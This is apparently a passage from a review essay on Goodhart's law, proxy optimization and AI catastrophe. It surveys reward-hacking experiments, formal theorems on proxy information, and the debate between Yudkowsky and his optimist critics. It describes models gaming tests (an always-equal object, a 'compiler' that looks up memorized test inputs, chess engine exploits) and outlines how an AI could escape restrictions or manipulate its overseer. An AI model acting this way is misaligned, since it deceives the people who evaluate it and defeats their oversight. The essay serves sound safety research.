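Model size affected different things in the two studies. Gao and colleagues started from language models that could already produce almost any text, so a larger model mainly had a better starting distribution. They also compared the two sizes at equal KL divergence, which leaves out any difference in how far each policy would move without a limit. In their runs, the larger policy moved less in the same number of steps. Pan and colleagues' agents had no competent starting policy to stay near, and small networks may have been unable to carry out the more complicated exploits.

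An example shows how a small gain in skill can cause a sudden loss. Suppose an honest plan has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 10. A loophole has a proxy score of 12 and a true value of −20 if the agent succeeds, and both are zero if it fails. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the loophole's expected proxy score is 9.6, so the agent chooses the honest plan. For an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, it is 10.2, so the agent chooses the loophole, and the average true value falls from 10 to −17.

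A KL penalty would make this switch gradual, because the penalized policy mixes the two plans instead of choosing one. Averaging over many prompts also hides sudden changes on individual prompts, which may be why the language-model curves look smooth. In Pan and colleagues' phase transitions, the proxy reward rose quickly as the true reward fell, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have mistaken the failure for a breakthrough.

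If the honest plan also scored 12, the agent would have no reason to use the loophole. Extra skill would then help, because only weaker agents would be unable to get a high score honestly. Whether capability makes a proxy failure worse therefore depends on whether the loophole scores higher than honest success and which is easier to achieve.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent results are mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined those features. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on them than on the visible ones.

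The worst gaps reached 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. More search did not reliably close the gaps. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorized test inputs. But an agent can also fail the hidden tests because it made an honest attempt and couldn't get the features to work together, so part of the advantage of stronger models is better engineering.

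*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger models exploited the reward less often. The lowest rate, with a 32-billion-parameter model and an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

In an experiment by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, exploiting a loophole was easier than solving the problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. One loophole was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. The average score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. On a sorting problem, the model first wrote an honest solution, but by step 140 it was submitting the always-equal object while writing that this did not solve the problem.

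Beigi and colleagues also asked the model, at each stage of training, whether a program was correct and whether the tests would accept it. The model's ability to answer these questions improved before cheating became common, and this ability predicted how much the model would cheat later. So the capability that matters may be knowledge of the proxy, which a model can acquire during training without getting larger.

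Initial skill can also keep a model from finding safe strategies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in small grid worlds where the visible reward left out safety. The models were competent from the start, so they settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had discovered the safe ones.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Gao and colleagues' test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a 4-billion-parameter language model as the judge and a 32-billion-parameter one as the gold standard. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings when the judge gave its verdict directly. When the judge reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak rating but began to decline after about 130 steps, compared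 with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around 460 steps.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because Raychev and colleagues compare policies by training steps, not KL divergence. The gold judge came from the same model family as the other judges and gave direct verdicts, so it may have favored policies trained on direct verdicts. A much larger judge from the same family showed no clear preference between the two kinds of policy in 80 comparisons.

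### A theorem about perfectly informed agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment completely and maximizes a fixed proxy exactly. The guarantees described earlier required a proxy to be accurate over every reachable outcome. Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information about the true goal a proxy must contain to be safe.

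In their model, an outcome is the whole result of the agent's behavior, such as the complete future record of a software system. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and they call such an objective "consequentialist". The designer has to fix the proxy without knowing the details of the environment the agent will face.

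The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. An outcome that is certain in one environment in a million and impossible in the rest has an attainability of one in a million.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two reference values:

- V₀ is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal. This is the baseline. They give the example of a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and does no harm.
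- V̄ is the average true reward when a fully informed agent maximizes an arbitrary objective. They expect this to be much lower than V₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world in ways that have nothing to do with what people want.

The safety threshold V† lies between these two values, and they call any performance below it catastrophic. On the four-grade scale, this is a loss below the baseline, and whether it amounts to ruin depends on what the rewards represent.

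Their first theorem says that if the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then

I ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, meaning the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. The attainability of the most attainable outcome is p, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an arbitrary objective. The last factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins. In bits, it is

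KL(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing what the agent can attain gives no information about which outcomes are good.

### The proof in a simple case

Suppose each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0, and only a small share s of outcomes are safe. Each outcome is attainable with probability p, and the agent can bring about any attainable outcome with certainty. Most policies still lead to safe outcomes, just as doing nothing usually leaves the world as it is, so the baseline is high. An agent with an arbitrary objective picks an attainable outcome without regard to safety, so V̄ = s.

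Suppose L = 1/p is a whole number. We can generate the attainable outcomes by assigning each outcome one of L colors at random and then drawing one color. The outcomes of that color are attainable, and the agent picks the one with the highest proxy score.

The designer doesn't know which color will come up, so the proxy has to work for all of them. Let Vᵢ be the chance that the top-scoring outcome of color i is safe. With a proxy that contains no information, Vᵢ would be s. Raising it above s takes at least KL(Vᵢ ‖ s) bits about the rewards of outcomes of that color. Rewards are independent, so information about one color doesn't help with another, and the requirements add up:

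I ≥ KL(V₁ ‖ s) + … + KL(V_L ‖ s).

The agent's average reward is the average of the Vᵢ, which must be at least V†. KL divergence is convex, so the sum is smallest when every Vᵢ equals V†. Therefore

I ≥ L · KL(V† ‖ s),

which is the theorem without the σ̄/2 term. The general version needs that term because rewards can be negative.

### What the bound amounts to

With a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-objective value of 0.01, the KL factor is 2.33 bits. The table uses the simple version of the formula with the same threshold.

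| Value under an arbitrary objective | KL factor | Minimum information if attainability is one in a million | Minimum information if attainability is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 bits | 3.7 kilobytes | 3.7 gigabytes |
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 92 kilobytes | 92 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| One in a million | 8.97 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

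Including the σ̄/2 term would roughly halve the third row.

For comparison, a human judgment about which of two answers is better conveys at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used for training convey at most 11 kilobytes. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, which already contain a lot of information about what people want. But no proxy can contain more information than its storage size. A reward model with 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 6 gigabytes, which is far above every minimum in the table for an attainability of one in a million. For one in a trillion, it is above the 3.7 gigabytes in the first row but far below the minimums in the other three rows.

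In the simple case, the bound is fairly close to what a designer would need. Suppose the designer lists about 700,000 safe outcomes and the agent brings about the first one it can. Marklund and colleagues describe such a list as a contingency plan. With an attainability of one in a million, there is an even chance that at least one outcome on the list is attainable. If only one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, so the list needs about 4.6 million bits, twice the theoretical minimum of 2.3 million.

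The requirement shrinks as outcomes become more attainable. If the agent could bring about any outcome, the minimum would be 2.33 bits, because the designer would only have to point to a single safe outcome. So in this model, a proxy is hard to write because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be available, and giving the agent more power over the world doesn't make it harder.

Most of the difficulty disappears if the designer can give more information later. In the simple case, an agent that knew which outcomes were attainable could propose them one at a time and ask whether each was safe, which would take about 100 questions on average. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continued learning about human preferences as a way around their result, but it works only if people can judge the proposals correctly.

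### How much depends on rare safety and independent rewards

The theorem assumes a large gap between the safety threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. As that value approaches the threshold, the bound shrinks to zero. When the value is 0.49 and the attainability is one in a million, the bound is only about 290 bits.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains an organization's software, and suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. With a threshold of 0.5, a KL factor of one terabyte would require safe outcomes to be as rare as one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens, since almost every possible record is nonsense. But many of those records would differ only in trivial details, and if one of them is safe, the others almost certainly are too, so their rewards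 would not be independent.

The theorem relies mainly on independence. Suppose instead that 100 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, and that an outcome is safe if seven particular features have the right values. About 0.8% of outcomes are then safe, nearly the same as in the main example. But the designer needs only 41 bits to specify the seven features and their right values, regardless of which outcomes the agent can attain. The agent then looks for an attainable outcome that meets all seven conditions.

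This assumes that the agent knows the general form of the goal and can check every feature. Human preferences are certainly more complicated than seven conditions. The theorem assumes the opposite, that no rule is shorter than a list. A more realistic bound would depend on the length of the shortest description of what people want, which the theorem doesn't address.

Marklund and colleagues extend the result to a limited form of generalization. They divide outcomes into known groups, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and rewards are independent across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance that the agent can bring about some outcome in the most attainable group.

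They argue that this hardly helps the designer. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a group is exactly as likely to be attainable as any one of its members. If outcomes are instead attainable independently, a larger group is much more likely to contain an attainable one. The table uses the same threshold and arbitrary-objective value as before, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

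| Outcomes per group | Minimum bits if a group is attainable all together or not at all | Minimum bits if outcomes are attainable independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 2.3 million | 3.7 |

The all-or-nothing assumption fits Marklund and colleagues' software example badly. An outcome in that example includes users' requests, which the agent mostly doesn't control. Two outcomes that differ by one word in a request can have the same value to the designer, but usually only one of them can happen in a given environment. The agent can therefore bring about some outcome in their group in many more environments than it can bring about either one. Marklund and colleagues say that real rewards are unlikely ever to fit such a division exactly, and they leave other forms of generalization to future work.

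### How a weak proxy can still beat the baseline

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that doesn't maximize the proxy outright but chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ · E[U] − KL(P ‖ P₀).

P₀ is a uniform mixture of the best policies one could choose without knowing the environment or the goal. The objective is the KL-penalized one from earlier sections with λ = 1/β, so a larger λ means more optimization pressure.

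The theorem shows that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give an average true reward above the baseline V₀. It requires only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others.

The proof uses the proxy U = ηV + noise, where the noise is independent of everything else. Shrinking η makes the information in the proxy as small as desired. At λ = 0, the average V rises with λ at a rate of η times the expected variance of V among the starting policies, which is positive. Slight optimization therefore helps, for the same reason as in the earlier result about the covariance of proxy and goal.

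But the gain can be tiny. Suppose there are 990 policies. Of these, 891 lead to the one good state of the world, worth 1, and the other 99 each lead to a different bad state, worth 0, so the baseline is 0.9. Let each state's proxy score be 0.1 times its true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. This proxy contains less than a hundredth of a bit of information about which state is good.

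| Optimization pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.055 (the best choice) | 0.90025 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 0.013 |

The best choice of λ gains 0.00025, and doubling that λ eliminates the gain. With unlimited optimization, the agent picks the state with the highest noise, which is the good state only 1.3% of the time. For weak proxies of this kind, the largest possible gain grows with the square of the signal η.

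The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, not that every weak proxy is useful. If a proxy consistently overrated the bad states, its covariance with the true value could be negative from the start, in which case even slight optimization would do harm.

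## Do these conditions support optimism about AI catastrophe?

The best-known argument from Goodhart's law to catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He assumes only small mistakes in the objective and a very powerful search, not a hostile AI or a badly wrong objective.

### How a small mistake could end in ruin

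In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky supposes that designers try to give an AI their true values V and end up giving it a slightly different utility function U. The AI looks for outcomes where U is very high. Some of these score well because they are good, and others because the designers' mistakes make U too high. A more powerful AI searches more outcomes, so it finds smaller mistakes. He compares the AI to a genie that isn't evil but exploits every loophole in a wish because it is "neutrally seeking out very large values of U".

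One of his examples has ten possible actions and an unbiased estimate of each one's value. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate takes a bad one about 90% of the time and gets about −17 on average, while a random choice would average −5. As in the coach's trial with wild long shots, the estimates vary most where V is lowest.

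Someone who knew how noisy each estimate was could shrink the noisy ones, as Smith and Winkler recommend, and avoid favoring options they overestimate. Yudkowsky replies that beliefs about the noise can also contain mistakes, and that a wide enough search will find those too.

He gives a similar answer to a more ambitious proposal, in which the AI treats U as an uncertain estimate and keeps learning what people want. The designers still have to give the AI a definition, T, of what it should learn about. As the AI learns, U gets closer to T, but T may differ from V. Suppose T defines human values by reference to human brains. A young AI is unsure what T implies, so it listens when people warn it not to kill the cat. A more advanced AI scans a brain, concludes that T means giving people heroin, and has nothing more to learn from people shouting "stop". The AI's uncertainty therefore protects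 people only until it decides what T implies.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* explains why a small mistake might destroy almost all value. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition, which spends eternity replaying one perfect experience. Another mind values the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries. A third values everything humans do except conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy what it achieves. He claims that some single omissions would be fatal, though not all.

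The philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects the two essays through extremal failure. A slightly wrong utility function U may track the true one, V, among familiar outcomes, but an extreme search covers far more outcomes, and the correlation may vanish there. Learning that an outcome has the highest possible U would then give us no information about its V, so we should expect its V to be no better than that of a random outcome. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, since it would need an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

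On the four-grade scale, Carlsmith's version ends in a return to baseline, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy-tailed errors. But the baseline for a search over every possible arrangement of matter is a random arrangement with no people in it, so the result is ruin unless something keeps the AI close to a tolerable starting point.

### The optimists' replies

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that nobody has shown how close an AI's values must be to ours. People differ from one another, and one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human decide the future.

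Grace also thinks that training may get AI systems' values close enough to human ones. She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never do. She suggests that forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. She can't describe a utility function very close to a human one that an AI might plausibly learn from a lot of data and that would still be a disaster.

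Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more confident. In their essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a much more pessimistic reply.

Past experience with flawed proxies is another reason for optimism, but a weak one. People use such proxies constantly, and most of the known failures did little harm. Light optimization improved the Reddit summaries, for example, and the Kenyan phone users did little damage to the rules that accounted for gaming. But these cases are not a fair sample, because researchers chose them for study. More importantly, someone could always notice the failure and drop the proxy. Small past losses are therefore good evidence about proxies that people can still correct, but little evidence about a system that could prevent correction.

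Yudkowsky grants the optimists that picking the option with the highest U works well if the proxy U and the true goal V are jointly normal and positively correlated. He also writes that no one had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which his argument holds, and Thomas and Kwa offered *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* as progress on that problem. So an imperfect proxy alone doesn't establish that catastrophe will follow. The disagreement is about what errors real proxies have and how hard real systems will search for them.

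### Whether a system stumbles on errors or looks for them

Goodhart's curse is worst if the AI finds nearly every error in the proxy. Best-of-n sampling finds far fewer, and gradient training finds only the errors that small, rewarded steps lead to.

An agent that understands how people score it can do better than either method, because it can work out which unusual action would score well. Beigi and colleagues trained a programming model that acquired this kind of knowledge before it began to cheat often. Maier and colleagues cite a case in which reasoning models playing a chess engine often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they couldn't win legally.

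In 2026, researchers caught coding agents gaming their tests, which is further evidence that capable systems find errors no designer planted. But each incident shows the true value at one level of optimization at most, so it doesn't show how that value changes as optimization gets weaker or stronger. People also hear about striking cases more often than about the many runs where nothing went wrong.

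On this point the evidence supports the pessimists, at least for agents that can reason about their own evaluation. But it doesn't show that such agents exploit every error they find. An agent has no reason to cheat when honest success scores just as well, as the earlier loophole example showed.

### Whether value has a floor

Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely, and Grace objects that they are weak evidence about smaller changes. Both can be right. Suppose we divide 10 units of resources among ten things that matter equally, and let the true value V be the tenth root of the product of the ten amounts. V is 1 when each gets one unit and 0 if any of them gets nothing. Suppose a learned proxy has the same form but gives one of the ten too little weight and the others slightly too much. A perfect optimizer of the proxy divides the resources in proportion to the proxy's weights.

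| Weight on the undervalued thing (correct weight 10%) | True value after full optimization |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0 |

Halving the weight reduces V by 2%, however powerful the optimizer is, while removing it eliminates all of V. So in this example, V is fragile to omissions but not to small errors in weighting. This disproves the claim that extreme optimization of any slightly wrong objective destroys nearly all value, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake an AI would make.

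In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth studies proxies that omit part of the true goal, using Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources. In his main example, the true goal V is the sum of two attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. Resource limits keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and the proxy counts only x. Fully optimizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V is 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of x = 3 and y = 3, where V is 6, but slightly better than one of x = 2 and y = 2, where V is 4.

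Neth rejects the earlier condition for unlimited loss as an explanation of proxy failure. It guarantees harm only if omitted attributes can fall far enough, and it never applies when V has a lower limit, even though optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm in that case. He instead proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which that attribute reaches its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimization pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum, so under this condition it must produce a world worse than today's.

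Assuming Actual Balance means assuming most of the conclusion, so the argument is only as strong as the case for that condition. Neth thinks it is plausible because today's world already gives some weight to the many things people value. He does not prove how soon the harm arrives, and he accepts that a proxy may help in the short run. The harm is also only a fall below the baseline, which need not be catastrophic.

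Protecting the omitted attribute can prevent the loss in his example. If y can't fall below 2, full optimization ends with y at 2 and the other attribute at 4, which returns V to its starting value of 6. If y can't fall below 2.5, V ends at about 6.3. But a lower limit helps only if it is high enough. V might be at its minimum when humans are extinct, in which case the existence of a minimum would be no comfort.

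Carlsmith argues that the extremal argument for thinking value is very fragile should also apply between people, because it puts no limit on how small the difference in values can be. Some of his friends would accept a future of repeated perfect experiences, or of pleasant experiences without contact with reality, which Yudkowsky considers nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks many humans with great power would still do far better than an AI that cared only about making paperclips. If so, small differences in values don't always matter as much as the argument implies.

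The comparison isn't fully reassuring, though. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that moral theories agree about familiar cases, such as not stealing from the poor, but recommend very different futures when people follow them to extremes. Nobody has tested how people's values would hold up under that much power.

These considerations support Grace's view of small errors in weighting and Yudkowsky's view of complete omissions. For example, few people would see much value in a future without conscious beings, whatever else it contained.

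### Whether learned values hold up far from the data

Whether training produces omissions or only errors in weighting depends on how a learned proxy behaves in unfamiliar situations. Grace's comparison with faces is weaker here than it first appears, because a face generator is trained to produce images like those in its training data, while an optimizer selects whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the data. The right comparison is with an image altered to get the highest possible score from a face detector, and such an image need not look like a face.

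Yudkowsky's example of a smile maximizer shows how a proxy can omit something that matters even when the training data contain it. Suppose an AI learns to value smiles because they accompany happiness. It would rate a world of happy people above an ordinary one, but a universe full of microscopic smiley faces far higher, even though that universe contains no happiness. The AI gives happiness itself no weight, and nothing in ordinary life would have revealed this.

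*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* makes a related criticism of Pope and Belrose, arguing that success on cases similar to the training data doesn't show success on cases beyond it. The author expects an AI to have little trouble predicting what people want, but sees a danger that it will care about something that matched those wants only during training. Humans, for example, understand reproduction well and still invented birth control. A model's accurate answers about human values therefore don't establish what it would pursue.

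The reward model measurements described earlier support the pessimists, since the models' errors were worst on the outputs of an optimized policy. Grace expects more data to shrink such errors, and data does this best when the labels cover those outputs. A proxy that people keep correcting can therefore remain accurate over a much wider range than a fixed one.

These experiments measured reward models under heavy optimization, not an advanced AI's own values. They also don't show that correction can continue indefinitely. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that repeatedly updating an AI from human feedback also sets a target, since a system could treat the whole process as maximizing human approval over the long term. Correction also requires that people survive each mistake and still control the system afterwards.

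### How close real systems get to the limit

Most of the theorems about catastrophe describe what happens as optimization becomes unlimited. Grace doubts that real systems will reach that limit. Perfect utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical agent falls short of it. A system might reliably tidy a house through a huge number of learned reflexes without looking for strange new ways to make houses tidier.

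She adds that buyers have a reason to prefer such systems if a strong maximizer is likely to do something harmful that its user didn't foresee. She concedes that the market would probably still produce more strong maximizing than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. She also notes that an AI needs long-term goals before it has a reason to take over the world. For example, a chess player who cares only about the current timed game shouldn't spend time gathering resources to become better at chess.

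Maier and colleagues begin their case for limiting optimization by claiming that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because model size and data are limited and training algorithms stop before finding the best solution. They count these shortfalls as further errors between what developers want and what they get. But the failure to find the best solution also keeps a system away from the limit of optimization, so it partly supports Grace's argument.

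Their other premise is that nobody can locate in advance the point at which V starts to fall. The measured curves support this, since a rising proxy score gives no warning of the fall. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early with a safety margin, or limiting a model's capacity so that further optimization is impossible. But a developer who doesn't know where V starts to fall can't tell how much margin is enough.

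Neth considers a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill" optimization. Developers keep optimizing a proxy while V rises, stop when V falls, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only the direction in which V is changing, and Neth thinks the rule is plausible for AI as long as the system lets people switch it off. The rule fails if the harm is delayed or if something else changes V at the same time. It also can't prevent ruin when the first sign of decline comes too late.

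Current evidence leans towards the optimists. Developers stop training after a finite amount of optimization, and the declines they have measured in the true goal happened while people could still discard the model. However, Neth expects optimization pressure to increase if developers keep scaling up computing power, and wide deployment would make each failure more harmful. Enough optimization could also cause ruin before reaching the mathematical limit, and no experiment has measured how much that would take.

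### Why simple models may be unable to test the claim

Kovarik and colleagues define the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. It is "weak" because it concerns only unlimited optimization, which may be impossible in practice, so someone who thinks AI poses little risk could still accept it. A quantitative version would state how much optimization would lead to extinction. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true, but ask what a model would need to test the argument for it.

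They lay out that argument in four steps:

- People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
- An AI with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Extreme disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment. The AI might also kill them first to stop them from interfering.
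- Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful AI.

They illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper that nobody ordered to stay inside, or rub out the chalk. It could also find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer.

A model can be used to evaluate this argument only if it represents what each step depends on. It must not have human concerns as basic ingredients, as it would if the AI had buttons marked "help" and "harm". The AI must be able to change or dismantle nearly everything, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The AI must also have at least one of its escape routes: other agents respond flexibly to it, it can copy itself, its restrictions are part of the world it can alter, or the world works in ways its designers don't know. The model's builders must also have at least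 tried to make it resemble reality.

Most of the models in this literature fail several of these conditions. In the theorems about tails, V is a number attached to each outcome, and there is no modeled world for an optimizer to dismantle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take their attributes as given, and their optimizer can't alter the rules that constrain it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers any outcome an agent might bring about, but it assigns rewards directly to outcomes and doesn't derive extinction from how the world works. These models can show that a particular step is possible or that a general claim is false, but neither they nor the favorable theorems about light-tailed errors can establish how likely extinction is.

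Adding the missing features would probably make a model too complicated to analyze. A proof requires experts to find strategies and show that they are nearly optimal, which they can do for some variants of poker but not for the real world. Testing the claim directly by experiment would mean building very powerful AI, which is dangerous if the claim is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that human extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

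This conclusion applies more to the argument as a whole than to its parts. Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the question into separate problems and study each with a simpler model. For example, people can already test whether agents in a sealed environment get around restrictions, or whether a learned goal holds up in unfamiliar situations. Such tests become less informative as systems become more capable, because if a system doesn't escape today, we learn only that it lacked the ability or a reason to.
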